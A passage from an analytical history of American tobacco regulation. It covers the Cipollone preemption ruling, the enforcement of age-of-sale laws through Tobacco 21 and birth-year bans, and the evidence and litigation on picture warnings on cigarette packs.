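Mihm also writes in the column that the 1965 Act "effectively stopped smokers from filing lawsuits". A warning can protect a company from a lawsuit in two ways. The company can argue that federal law already dictates what it must say, so state courts can't require more. It can also tell the jury that the smoker knew the risk and accepted it.

Rose Cipollone's case tested both arguments. Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. She and her husband sued three cigarette companies in 1983, the year before she died, and her son eventually took over the case. Several of the family's claims were for failure to warn, which alleged that the companies had not told customers enough about the danger. The companies replied that the labeling Acts protected them from any liability for their conduct after 1965. In 1986 a federal appeals court largely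 agreed, and four others adopted similar reasoning over the next three years. New Jersey's highest court took the opposite view.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the dispute by reading the two Acts separately. The 1965 Act provided that no other "statement" about smoking and health "shall be required". The Court held that this stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing different warnings but did not prevent smokers from suing for damages. The 1969 Act went further, barring any "requirement or prohibition" under state law that was based on smoking and health and concerned advertising or promotion. An award of damages enforces a legal duty, so it can also be a requirement.

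The 1969 Act therefore barred claims that the companies' later advertising or promotion should have included more or clearer warnings. It also barred the claim that cheerful advertisements had neutralized the official warning, because a rule against playing down a danger is the converse of a rule requiring a warning.

Smokers could still sue companies for negligent testing or research, for breaking a promise made in an advertisement, for lying, or for conspiring to hide the facts. In the Court's view, the duty not to deceive applies to every business and is not a rule about smoking and health.

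Only four of the nine justices fully supported this compromise on the 1969 Act. Three would have allowed all the claims and two would have barred them all, so the Court barred some claims by six votes to three and allowed the others by seven to two.

The column's claim about lawsuits is therefore too strong. Smokers had been suing since the 1950s and kept suing after 1965. The Court noted that the companies appeared never to have used the 1965 Act's preemption clause as a defense before this case. If their lawyers planned the clause to block smokers' lawsuits, as Brandt argues, they left it unused for almost 20 years. It did protect the companies once they used it. For several years the appeals courts read it more broadly than the Supreme Court eventually would, and after 1992 a company that printed the official warning was still protected from claims that its advertising should have said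 more.

Cipollone's jury largely accepted the argument that the smoker knew the risk. The jurors found that one company, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn before 1966, but they assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Cipollone for knowingly facing a danger, so her estate received nothing. They awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises to customers, and the appeals court then ordered a new trial on several issues. The jury also rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, although the trial judge thought the evidence indicated a "sophisticated conspiracy" to undermine the medical research. It isn't clear how much the label influenced the jurors, since Cipollone had smoked for more than 20 years before there was one.

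The labeling Acts did not limit the states' power over sales to minors. The Senate committee responsible for the 1969 bill wrote that the bill would "in no way affect" state laws on cigarette taxes, smoking in public buildings or sales to minors. Federal law therefore did not stop any state from enforcing its age limit in the 1970s and 1980s, though most states neglected to do so.

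## Enforcing and raising the age of sale, 1988 to 2026

In 1988 most American states had an age limit for buying tobacco, but hardly any enforced it. Over the next three decades the federal government tied grants to enforcement, paid for inspections of shops and raised the minimum age to 21. Clerks now refuse most of the underage buyers inspectors send in. Teenage smoking has also fallen sharply, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline those refusals caused.

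### How Congress made the states enforce their limits

The first serious attempts to enforce the age of sale were local. According to DiFranza and colleagues, public health advocates began trying in 1987 to reduce teenage smoking by making cigarettes harder to buy, and some towns started sending underage buyers into shops to see who would sell to them. In 1989 Woodridge, Illinois, combined such checks with licenses for sellers and a ban on possession by minors. The share of its middle-school students who smoked fell from 16 percent to 5 percent in just under two years, according to the Institute of Medicine.

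That drop proves little because there was no comparison town. But in the late 1990s, about 8 percent of Woodridge's high-school students smoked regularly, against 15.5 percent in nearby towns without active enforcement. Enforcement may not explain this difference, since a town that enforces the law so actively probably already disapproves of smoking. The program was cheap, at about $16 per shop per year.

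Elsewhere, shopkeepers faced little risk of being penalized for selling to minors. In 1992 federal investigators found only two states enforcing their age limits. The health department estimated that three-quarters of the country's roughly one million tobacco outlets sold to minors, and that these sales totaled more than $1 billion a year.

Congress responded that July with the Synar Amendment, named after Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma. It required every state to prohibit tobacco sales to people under 18 and to enforce the prohibition. A state that failed could lose up to 40 percent of its federal grant for preventing and treating drug abuse. This was a serious threat because a state that lost the money might have to cut drug treatment. In 1984, Congress had similarly pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

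The health department took four years to issue detailed rules. From 1996, each state had to make unannounced inspections of a random sample of its tobacco sellers every year. It had until 2003 to bring illegal sales down to 20 percent of attempts or fewer. The rules did not let states spend the grant on inspections, so they had to find the money themselves. The rules also did not require states to punish shops that failed, but the Institute of Medicine reports that federal officials pressed some states to use the inspections to penalize sellers and not merely to educate them.

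### What the compliance checks found

In a typical compliance check, a supervised teenager between 13 and 17 walks into a shop and asks for cigarettes. The teenager is usually a nonsmoker with no visible tattoos or piercings. Some show their own identification, and others say they forgot it. Some complete the purchase, and others back out once the clerk agrees to sell. The supervisor may watch from inside the shop or wait outside for a report.

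The share of checks in which clerks sold to the underage buyer fell quickly, from 40.1 percent in 1997 to a low of 8.5 percent in 2011, according to *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*, from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that runs the program. The worst state's rate in 1997 was 72.7 percent. By 2006 every state had met the 20 percent target, allowing for a margin of error of three percentage points. SAMHSA's *Synar Program Annual Reports* show that the national rate rose slowly after 2011, reaching 9.8 percent in 2014, when the government found a state out of compliance for the first time since 2005.

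These figures probably make shops look more compliant than they are. A state can lose federal money if its shops do badly on the test, so the officials who design it have a reason to make it easy. Unlike nonsmoking volunteers, teenagers who smoke also learn which shops and clerks will serve them, tell their friends, and find ways to look older. When researchers compared the two groups, teenage smokers behaving as they normally would were substantially more likely to succeed in buying tobacco.

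This bias makes each year's figure wrong, but the improvement since 1997 is still real if the bias stayed about the same from year to year. Clerks may have become better at spotting the volunteers, though, in which case some of the improvement is not real either.

Some states still did much better than others. In a 2005 study, Joseph DiFranza, a physician at the University of Massachusetts, compared 26 enforcement strategies in the ten states with the highest compliance and the ten with the lowest. He concluded that success required a plan, one agency in charge, continuing inspections, state funding, prosecution of violators, penalties, and effective education for merchants. Most early age-of-sale laws had come with almost none of these.

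Hawaii's current system has most of them, but a shop owner whose clerk sells to a teenager may keep the profit and face no penalty. The University of Hawaii surveys shops for the annual federal report, while county police separately send in underage volunteers accompanied by plainclothes officers. The Hawaii Department of Health's *Annual Synar Report* (2026) lists 88 citations from 1,166 police checks in the year to June 2025, a failure rate of about 7.5 percent. All 88 went to salesclerks, because state law does not provide for citing the owner. The tax department may consider a violation when deciding whether to suspend a shop's tobacco permit. The health department did not know how many permits the state had suspended or how many clerks had paid a fine.

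### The industry's own programs

Cigarette companies offered to run retailer training themselves. In 1990 the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, launched "It's the Law", which gave shops signs and stickers about the age limit. An industry-backed coalition launched "We Card" in 1995. R.J. Reynolds had refused to supply such signs in 1952, but by the 1990s the companies faced the prospect of much stricter laws.

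A 1991 Philip Morris discussion paper proposed judging the industry's youth program by whether legislatures passed fewer restrictions on sales and marketing, and whether business, parent and teacher groups became more supportive. It did not include a fall in teenage smoking as a measure of success.

Educating retailers reduced illegal sales in many of the studies that the Institute of Medicine reviewed, but had no effect in others. In one study that tested education with and without enforcement, education alone reduced illegal sales slightly, and adding enforcement reduced them much more. A company that wanted to look responsible without losing many young customers would have had good reason to prefer retailer training to inspections.

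### The FDA's rule and the states' lawsuits

In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule limiting tobacco sales to minors and advertising that appealed to them. It claimed authority to regulate tobacco by arguing that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The industry sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4, holding that Congress had not given the agency that authority.

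By then the states had won some of the same restrictions through lawsuits. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the major companies to recover what the state had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Every other state followed. Four settled separately for $40 billion, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998, in which the companies agreed to pay $206 billion by 2025.

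The companies also agreed to stop handing out free samples except in places restricted to adults, to stop mailing gifts without proof of the recipient's age, and to sell cigarettes in packs of at least 20, which cost a child more than a smaller pack would. They gave up the right to challenge in court any state or local tobacco law passed before June 1998. This protected many of the laws that states had adopted to satisfy the Synar Amendment.

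The agreement may have affected teenagers most by making cigarettes more expensive. Companies raised their prices after they settled, and the average price of a pack rose by about three-quarters after inflation between 1997 and 2003. That increase includes taxes, so the settlement accounts for only part of it.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, and the agency reissued its rule the following year. Federal law now set a minimum age of 18. Clerks had to check photo identification for anyone under 27, and vending machines and self-service displays could remain only in places that admitted no minors. But the Act barred the FDA from raising the age above 18 or banning tobacco sales in a whole category of shop, such as pharmacies. States and towns could still set a higher age.

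The FDA also began paying states to inspect shops. These inspections are meant to catch offenders, not to estimate a national violation rate, so inspectors send in 16- and 17-year-olds to try to buy tobacco and concentrate on neighborhoods where they expect more violations. By 2014 the agency had awarded more than $100 million in contracts, and inspectors had made over 249,000 visits. These led to 12,600 warning letters and 1,160 fines, or roughly one fine for every 215 visits. The Institute of Medicine could not say how much the inspections had improved compliance, because the FDA did not measure it.

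Sellers on the internet escaped almost entirely. California began requiring them to verify buyers' ages in 2002, and an evaluation found that none complied.

### Why most refusals still let teenagers buy

If every shop refuses 80 percent of underage buyers, the federal target, a teenager who tries ten shops has about an 89 percent chance of buying tobacco at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If every shop refuses 95 percent, the chance is still about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

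The stricter standard still makes cigarettes harder to buy. At 80 percent refusal, a teenager needs five attempts on average to get a pack, compared with 20 at 95 percent. The Institute of Medicine calls this a search-time cost. The added time and embarrassment discourage buying much as a higher price does, and most studies find that teenagers respond to price more than older smokers do. Enforcement could therefore reduce smoking even if every determined teenager eventually managed to buy cigarettes.

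The calculation assumes that all shops behave alike. If a fifth of shops served every teenager and the rest served none, inspectors would still report a rate of 20 percent, and a teenager's first search would take about as long as before. Afterward, though, the teenager could go straight back to the shop that sold the first pack. In such a town, closing down the regular offenders would reduce teenagers' access far more than making the other clerks slightly more careful. Repeat inspections seem to help with regular offenders. In most of the studies that followed individual shops, those that inspectors had already checked were less likely to sell to minors later.

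### Whether enforcement reduced smoking

The best-known negative result comes from a two-year study in Massachusetts, in which three communities enforced their age limits and three similar ones did not. Minors working for the researchers tried to buy tobacco from every seller twice a year, and 22,021 high-school students answered surveys about smoking. At the start, 68 percent of sellers supplied the minors. By the end, 82 percent of sellers in the enforcing communities refused, compared with 45 percent in the others. Yet teenagers in the enforcing communities reported only a small drop in their ability to buy cigarettes, and they smoked as much as before. The Institute of Medicine says smoking increased in those communities, but the researchers' own summary reports no difference between the two groups.

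A trial in Minnesota was more successful. Forster, Murray and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of community policies to reduce youth access to tobacco*, randomly divided 14 communities into two groups of seven. In one group, organizers campaigned for stricter rules for 32 months, and all seven communities passed comprehensive ordinances. Daily smoking among adolescents rose in both groups, but less in the group with the campaigns.

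Random assignment makes this better evidence than the Massachusetts study, where the researchers matched communities instead. The result is puzzling, though, because underage buyers' success rate fell only slightly more than in the control group, and the difference could easily have been chance. The test purchases may have missed a real change in the shops. Or nearly three years of public meetings and newspaper stories may have made smoking less acceptable, in which case the campaign worked, but not because shops refused to sell to minors.

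In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined the available studies and concluded that youth-access programs did not work. They found eight usable studies, according to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's critical summary of their review, *Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking*. Places where more shops obeyed the law did not have fewer teenage smokers. In the five studies with control groups and suitable data, enforcement lowered the share of teenagers who smoked by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.9. Glantz told reporters that the laws were "a waste of time" and took money from measures that did work, such as higher taxes and smoke-free bars, according to HealthDay's *Study Faults Laws Barring Tobacco Sales to Minors*.

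This was more than the numbers could support. The interval allows a reduction of six percentage points, and since nearly 35 percent of high-school students smoked in 1995, that would have meant about one smoker in six. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination also notes that Fichtenberg and Glantz searched only one database, apparently did not assess the quality of the studies, and treated results from the same community at different times as separate. Their margins of error were probably too narrow as well. The review is good evidence that nobody had yet demonstrated a reliable effect, but it does not show that there was none.

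DiFranza and colleagues used national data to argue the opposite in 2009. They matched 16,244 tenth-graders surveyed in 2003 with their states' records on compliance checks since 1997. For each additional percentage point of compliance, the odds that a student smoked daily were 2 percent lower, after adjusting for cigarette prices and students' backgrounds. Average compliance had risen by 10.4 points, so they credited enforcement with a 20.8 percent reduction in the odds of daily smoking. By the same method, they credited higher prices with a 47 percent reduction.

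The figure of 20.8 percent comes from multiplying 2 percent by 10.4, but successive reductions compound, which lowers the estimate to about 19 percent. The confidence interval for the effect of each point runs from 1 to 4 percent, so the total could be from about 10 to 35 percent.

The starting point is also questionable. DiFranza and colleagues put average compliance in 1997 at 77.2 percent in the 36 states they studied, but SAMHSA's national figure for that year implies about 60 percent. The choice of states may explain some of this gap, but if compliance rose by much more than 10 points, the same method would produce a much larger estimate of enforcement's effect.

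A correlation across states doesn't prove that enforcement caused the decline. States where people disliked smoking may have enforced the law better and also had fewer teenage smokers. DiFranza and colleagues reply that cigarette prices reflect a state's attitude to tobacco, and that adjusting for price did not change their result. Their reply is reassuring but not conclusive, because a state may tax cigarettes heavily just to raise money.

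If the effect is real, even a generous enforcement budget of $150 per shop per year would cost $330 for each year of life saved, by their estimate, compared with at least $10,000 for colorectal cancer screening.

DiFranza returned to the dispute in a 2012 review, arguing that earlier reviewers had grouped programs that cut off sales with programs that did not. In the Massachusetts communities, for example, shops passed most of their tests, but teenagers could still buy cigarettes nearly as easily as before, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they couldn't. This argument risks excusing any failure, because supporters can say that enforcement was too weak whenever smoking does not fall. To avoid this, researchers have to decide what counts as a real disruption of sales before they look at the smoking figures.

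Finland offers a cleaner comparison. It raised its minimum age from 16 to 18 in 1995, with no immediate effect on smoking. In 2000 it began requiring shops to make and carry out plans to prevent underage sales. Daily smoking then fell among 14- and 16-year-olds but not among 18-year-olds, who could still buy legally. A price increase or a national advertising campaign would probably have affected all three groups. Together with the American results, this suggests that an age limit modestly reduces regular smoking once shops enforce it, though higher prices seem to reduce it more.

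### Cigarettes from friends and relatives

Shops are only one source of cigarettes for minors. The table shows how American high-school students who smoked said they got cigarettes in the previous month. The data come from a 2012 national survey that the Institute of Medicine analyzed, and students could give more than one answer.

| How they got cigarettes | Under 15 | 15 to 17 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
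| Bought a pack themselves | 10.8% | 20.3% | 71.1% |
| Had someone else buy a pack | 31.4% | 36.6% | 9.9% |
| Asked someone for a cigarette | 32.3% | 34.4% | 23.8% |
| Took one that someone offered | 46.9% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

The jump at 18 suggests that the age limit changes where teenagers get cigarettes. According to SAMHSA, the share of smokers under 18 who usually bought their own cigarettes in a shop or gas station fell from nearly 39 percent in 1995 to 14 percent by 2011. But shops were still an important source for older teenagers. In another survey, from 2010 to 2013, 47 percent of twelfth-grade smokers under 18 had recently bought cigarettes from a clerk.

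By 2015, 48 states prohibited people from giving tobacco to minors as well as selling it to them. The Institute of Medicine found no evidence that anyone enforced the bans on giving, and did not expect that to change. These bans are hard to enforce because people can give tobacco to minors anywhere, including in places inspectors can't watch. States were more willing to punish minors themselves. In 44 states, minors could be penalized for buying, using or possessing tobacco, usually with a fine of $5 to $300, and in nine they could lose their driver's license.

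When shops become stricter, teenagers rely more on friends and relatives for cigarettes. Whether they smoke less depends on how much of the lost supply these sources replace. DiFranza and colleagues argue that they replace only part of it, because the teenage daily smokers who supply beginners become less willing to share when they have to try several shops for each pack. Glantz replies that beginners need so few cigarettes that even a much smaller supply is enough to get them started.

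The youngest teenagers probably have the hardest time finding another source of tobacco. When shops in Oregon became stricter, eleventh-graders turned from shops to friends, but eighth-graders did the reverse. This may be because the younger students had relied on underage friends who could no longer buy enough to share.

Teenagers' impressions also suggest that friends did not fully replace shops as a source of cigarettes. The share of eighth-graders who thought they could get cigarettes fairly or very easily fell from 77 percent in 1996 to 50 percent in 2013. Among tenth-graders it fell from 90 percent to 70 percent, still a majority. But as smoking became less common, fewer students would have had a friend to ask, so stricter shops can't explain the whole decline.

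### Raising the age to 21

The strongest argument for a minimum age of 21 is that it makes it harder for minors to get cigarettes from friends. When the limit is 18, many high-school students are old enough to buy cigarettes legally for younger classmates. Few younger students know a 21-year-old nearly as well as they know these classmates. For this reason, the Institute of Medicine expected a limit of 21 to have its greatest proportional effect on smokers aged 15 to 17, even though the law already forbade shops to sell to them.

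Many states had set the age at 21 in the early twentieth century, but the modern movement began in Needham, Massachusetts. The town's board of health raised the age in 2005, using its power to make "reasonable health regulations". By November 2014, New York City and 22 Massachusetts towns had a limit of 21.

Advocates credited Needham's rule with a steep fall in smoking, but in 2015 the Institute of Medicine found no published data to support this. The few local figures had no baseline from before the change. A later comparison with 16 nearby communities found that smoking among high-school students fell faster in Needham between 2006 and 2010. This result is encouraging, but a single town can differ from its neighbors in many other ways.

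Congress had asked for a study of higher age limits in the same 2009 Act that barred the FDA from imposing one. The study committee had no good evaluation of any place with a limit of 21, so its members used their judgment to estimate how much each possible limit would reduce the number of people in each age group who start smoking. They chose from values between 5 and 30 percent, then put their estimates into two computer models of the American population.

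The models predicted that a national limit of 21 would eventually make smoking about 12 percent (not 12 percentage points) less common than it would otherwise be. A limit of 19 would reduce it by only about 3 percent, and a limit of 25 by about 16 percent. Among people born between 2000 and 2019, a limit of 21 would prevent about a tenth of premature deaths from smoking. The committee's summary puts this at 249,000 deaths, while a detailed table in the Institute of Medicine's report gives 223,000. The committee advised readers to rely on the percentages. Most of the benefit would take at least 30 years to appear, because smoking usually kills people in middle or old age.

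The committee drew some of its confidence from research on the drinking age. States raised the drinking age to 21 at different times in the 1980s, which let researchers compare them. Of 33 high-quality analyses of how much people drank, 11 found that a higher age reduced drinking, one found the opposite, and the rest found no clear effect. The evidence on traffic crashes was stronger, and one study estimated a reduction of 16 percent. But fatal crashes among young people did not fall in counties within 25 miles of a state with a lower drinking age, presumably because young people there could drive across the border to drink. This was a good reason to prefer one national age for tobacco to different local ones.

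Congress adopted a national minimum age of 21 for tobacco sales on December 20, 2019, as part of a spending bill. The law makes it illegal for "any retailer to sell a tobacco product to any person younger than 21" (quoted in UCSF, 2019). PTAF's *Federal Tobacco 21 FAQ* (2020) explains that states do not have to pass matching laws, but they must still show that their shops obey the federal limit to receive their full drug-abuse grant.

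The same law reduced the penalty for states that fail. Under the original Synar Amendment, a state could lose 10 percent of the grant in the first year and 40 percent later. The penalty is now 10 percent. A state can avoid it by submitting a plan within 90 days to bring illegal sales back down to 20 percent, according to Austin (2021), in a document for North Dakota's legislature.

Enforcement was slow to catch up with the new age limit. *Evaluation of neighborhood deprivation and store characteristics*, a study of shops in Virginia, explains that the law allowed a three-year phase-in and that inspectors in 2019 and 2020 still counted only sales to people under 18 as violations. Some places kept using younger buyers to test shops after that. In focus groups for *Strengthening Tobacco 21 implementation and enforcement to reduce tobacco-related health disparities*, one participant described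 a local officer who had used a 15-year-old. A clerk who turns away a 15-year-old may still sell to a 19-year-old, so such a check does not show whether shops obey the higher limit.

The federal law's effect is hard to measure. About 6 percent of high-school students smoked cigarettes in 2019, down from almost 35 percent in 1995, so most of the decline came before the national age of sale rose. Because the limit changed everywhere at once, researchers have no states without it for comparison. Studies of the cities and states that raised the age first are more useful, and they have mostly found less smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds after the change, although the estimates vary.

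Evidence from a smaller increase in England and Wales supports the same conclusion. When the two countries raised the age from 16 to 18 in 2007, smoking fell about three times as much among 16- and 17-year-olds as among adults.

### Bans by year of birth

Unlike an ordinary age limit, which only makes people wait, a birth-year ban means that nobody born on or after a set date may ever buy tobacco legally. The effective minimum age therefore rises by a year every year.

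New Zealand was the first country to pass such a law, in 2022, for everyone born from 2009 onward. A new government repealed it in early 2024, before it took effect, so it provides no evidence about whether such laws work. The Maldives' ban took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers people born from 2007 onward, including tourists, and prohibits them from using tobacco as well as buying it.

The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026, as Partridge (2026) reported in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* for the country's association of public health directors. In early December 2026 the minimum age is still 18, but from January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. Adults who buy these products for them will also commit an offence, according to the NHS's *What is the new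 law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026).

The campaign group ASH calls the change "the beginning of the end for smoking" in *New year, new smokefree future*. Any such end will come slowly, because the oldest people covered by the ban turn 18 on the day it starts, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes on December 31 will lose the right to do so. For the first few years the law will work much like a limit of 19, then 20, then 21. Later, shops will have the new task of checking the identification of people who are obviously adults. In 2040, for example, a clerk will have to refuse a customer of 30 and serve one of 32.

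The supply from friends should shrink over time. An 18-year-old in 2027 will have plenty of 19-year-old friends who can still buy legally, but by 2040 a 16-year-old will need a buyer who is at least 31. This extends the argument for a limit of 21, but it depends on shops continuing to refuse customers who are clearly adults. No country has tried that for long enough to know whether they will.

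## Picture warnings and what they achieved, 2001 to 2026

American cigarette packs still carry the four text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. By 2021 more than 120 countries required packs to show pictures of the harm smoking does (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*). Pictures hold people's attention better than text and prompt some smokers to try to quit, but higher prices have probably reduced smoking several times as much.

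### From color pictures to plain packs

In 2001, Canada became the first country to require full-color picture warnings. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization treaty adopted in 2003, helped the idea spread. Article 11 of the treaty calls for warnings on at least 30 percent of the pack, and preferably 50 percent (Noar, Francis and colleagues, 2016, *The impact of strengthening cigarette pack warnings*). It permits pictures but does not require them, though later guidelines call them "far more effective" than text. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

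Australia went further in 2012 with plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colors and leaves the brand name in a standard typeface. At the same time, it enlarged its picture warnings from 30 to 75 percent of the front of the pack. Canada also moved to 75 percent in 2012 and adopted plain packs in 2020. In 2024 it replaced its pictures and became the first country to require a warning on each cigarette, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*. A warning on the cigarette itself can reach a teenager who takes one from a friend and never handles the pack.

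Picture warnings eventually lose their effect, as text warnings do, because a pack-a-day smoker may see the pack about 7,300 times a year. This is a good reason to replace the pictures regularly.

### What the trials found

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Picture warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of 17 measures, including attention, emotional reactions and intention to quit. But most of the experiments showed the warnings on a screen, and hardly any measured whether participants later smoked less.

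The best evidence about behavior comes from *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, half to picture warnings and half to text warnings. Participants brought a week's supply of their own cigarettes to each visit, and staff stuck the labels on. The picture labels covered the top half of the front and back of each pack. The text labels went on the side, over the existing warning, so that both groups had a new sticker on their packs.

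Over four weeks, 40 percent of the picture group and 34 percent of the text group tried to quit for at least a day. That is about one extra attempt for every 17 smokers. By the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group had gone a week without smoking, compared with 3.8 percent of the text group. This difference is less certain, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

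These figures rely on what smokers reported, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Four weeks is also too short to show how many people quit for good or how quickly the pictures lost their effect. Because the picture labels were larger and more prominent than the text labels, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures.

The pictures did not make smokers think they were more likely to come to harm. Both groups rated the likelihood at an average of 3.4 on a scale of one to five. But the picture group felt more fear, thought more about the warning and talked about quitting more often. A warning may therefore work mainly by reminding smokers of a danger they already know about when they reach for a cigarette.

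Strong and colleagues ran a longer trial with a less encouraging result. They recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit, and for three months sold them cigarettes in ordinary American packs, packs with Australian picture warnings, or blank packs with only the American text warning. The picture group thought more about quitting than the group with ordinary packs, but did not smoke significantly less. At the end, 5.5 percent of the picture group had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7 percent of those with ordinary packs.

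This trial was too small to contradict the earlier one. Its results are compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of quitting to almost a fourfold increase, and the 53 percent increase that Brewer and colleagues estimated is well within that range. Volunteers for the first trial may also have been unusually interested in quitting, whereas those in the second had said they were not ready. Pictures may mainly influence people who already have some desire to quit, though neither trial tested this directly.

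The blank packs also provide some evidence about plain packaging. Smokers who received them enjoyed their cigarettes as much as before, while those who received the picture packs came to enjoy theirs less. This suggests that the pictures mattered more than the missing logos. But the trial couldn't reproduce a country where every pack is plain. It also left out people who had never smoked, and plain packs may do more to deter them than to change daily smokers' habits.

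### What happened when countries changed their packs

The 2016 review by Noar and colleagues covers 32 studies of countries that strengthened their warnings, with more than 800,000 participants. The clearest change was in knowledge, which increased in all 12 studies that measured it. On average, the share of people who knew about a given health effect rose by about four percentage points, and by seven points for effects that the old warnings had not mentioned.

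The results for smoking were mixed. Quit attempts increased in four of seven studies, and smoking became less common in six of nine. When the reviewers pooled those nine studies, they found a fall of four percentage points that could easily have been due to chance. Without a Brazilian study that compared surveys about 20 years apart, the fall was two points and statistically significant. Leaving that study out is reasonable, since much besides the warnings changed in Brazil over that time, but the significant result is not very secure because it depends on that choice.

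A bigger weakness is that 26 of the 32 studies had no control country, and 17 took only two measurements. If smoking was already declining, a lower figure after the new warnings may only reflect that decline.

Governments tend to introduce several measures at once. In Uruguay, adult smoking fell from 35 percent in 2005 to 29 percent in 2009, after the country adopted picture warnings and raised tobacco taxes. Canada's smoking rate fell from 25 to 23 percent after picture warnings appeared in 2001, but the country also raised tobacco taxes and introduced smoke-free laws during that period.

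Australia is a better test because fewer other policies changed. When its first pictures appeared in 2006, together with a media campaign, annual calls to the national quitline almost doubled, from 84,422 to 164,850. But the new packs also displayed the phone number more prominently, and the one study that looked for an increase in short-term quitting found none. After larger pictures and plain packs arrived together in 2012, fieldworkers at outdoor cafés saw 6.6 percent of customers smoking, down from 8.3 percent a year earlier, but this count can't separate the effects of the two changes.

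An earlier review of 21 studies found most of them to be of poor quality and the evidence on smoking behavior inconclusive. Noar and colleagues are more optimistic. The trial by Brewer and colleagues gives them some support, because quit attempts rose by six points in the trial and by an average of four in the national studies. However, Noar and Brewer co-authored the trial and both reviews, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

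### How labels compare with taxes and other measures

Countries rarely change one policy at a time, so researchers use simulations to estimate each policy's effect. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* (Levy, de Almeida and Szklo, 2012) covers Brazil, where the adult smoking rate fell from about 35 percent in 1989 to 18.5 percent in 2008. The model follows a simulated population year by year as people start smoking, quit and relapse.

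With every policy frozen at its 1989 level, the model produced a smoking rate of 31 percent in 2010. With the policies Brazil adopted, the rate was 16.8 percent, or 46 percent lower. Further runs included one policy at a time. The last column of the table shows each policy's share of the combined effect.

| Policy | Reduction in 2010 smoking rate from this policy alone | Share of combined effect |
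|---|---|---|
| Higher prices, mostly from taxes | 27.1% | 48% |
| Limits on marketing | 7.7% | 14% |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 14% |
| Help with quitting | 5.5% | 10% |
| Health warnings | 4.4% | 8% |
| Media campaigns | 3.5% | 6% |
| Limits on sales to minors | 0.2% | Under 1% |

By this estimate, higher prices had about six times the effect of warnings. Adjusted for inflation, cigarettes in Brazil cost 2.3 times as much in 2010 as in 1989. The country's warnings were also strong by then, having included pictures covering the whole back of the pack since 2001.

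The shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Levy and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies and expert advice, that strong picture warnings immediately reduce smoking by 4 percent and then raise the quitting rate by 10 percent. They allowed for the true effects to be up to 50 percent smaller or larger. The model closely matched Brazil's total decline, but a different division among the policies could have produced the same total.

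The model also underestimated the decline in smoking among young adults. It predicted a 42 percent fall among men aged 18 to 24, but surveys showed a 57 percent fall. Levy and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked better on this group than they had assumed, because Brazil had tested the warnings on young people.

The figure for limits on sales to minors is tiny because the model assumes that such limits have little effect without regular compliance checks. It assumes that strict enforcement would reduce smoking among under-16s by 30 percent. If Brazil had begun enforcing its limits strictly in 2011, the model projects that its smoking rate in 2050 would be about 5 percent lower than otherwise. The range for that projection starts at zero because many studies have found no effect.

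### Why American packs still carry the 1984 text

Congress ordered picture warnings in the same 2009 Act that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The Act listed nine new sentences, including "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you," and required the FDA to add color pictures. The warnings were to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack, but as of 2026 none of them has become mandatory.

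The FDA issued its first rule in 2011, with nine pictures and a quitline number, and said the rule's aim was to reduce smoking. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down under the First Amendment. The court found that the FDA had "not provided a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. The best evidence came too late for the case, from the trial that Brewer and colleagues began in 2014 using pictures the FDA had originally proposed.

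The outcome depended on which legal test the court used. When the government regulates commercial speech, it usually has to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. An easier test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs.

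Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may require a business to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The court in Washington used the stricter test in 2012, partly because it thought *Zauderer* covered only disclosures that prevent deception. It abandoned that view in a 2014 case about meat labels.

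The FDA's second rule, issued in March 2020, suited the easier test better. This time the agency said its purpose was to "promote greater public understanding" of the risks, rather than to reduce smoking. Studies of national warnings provide much stronger evidence that warnings improve understanding than that they reduce smoking. A Texas judge still ruled for the companies in 2022, but in March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed the decision. It held that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial and that the rule satisfied the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

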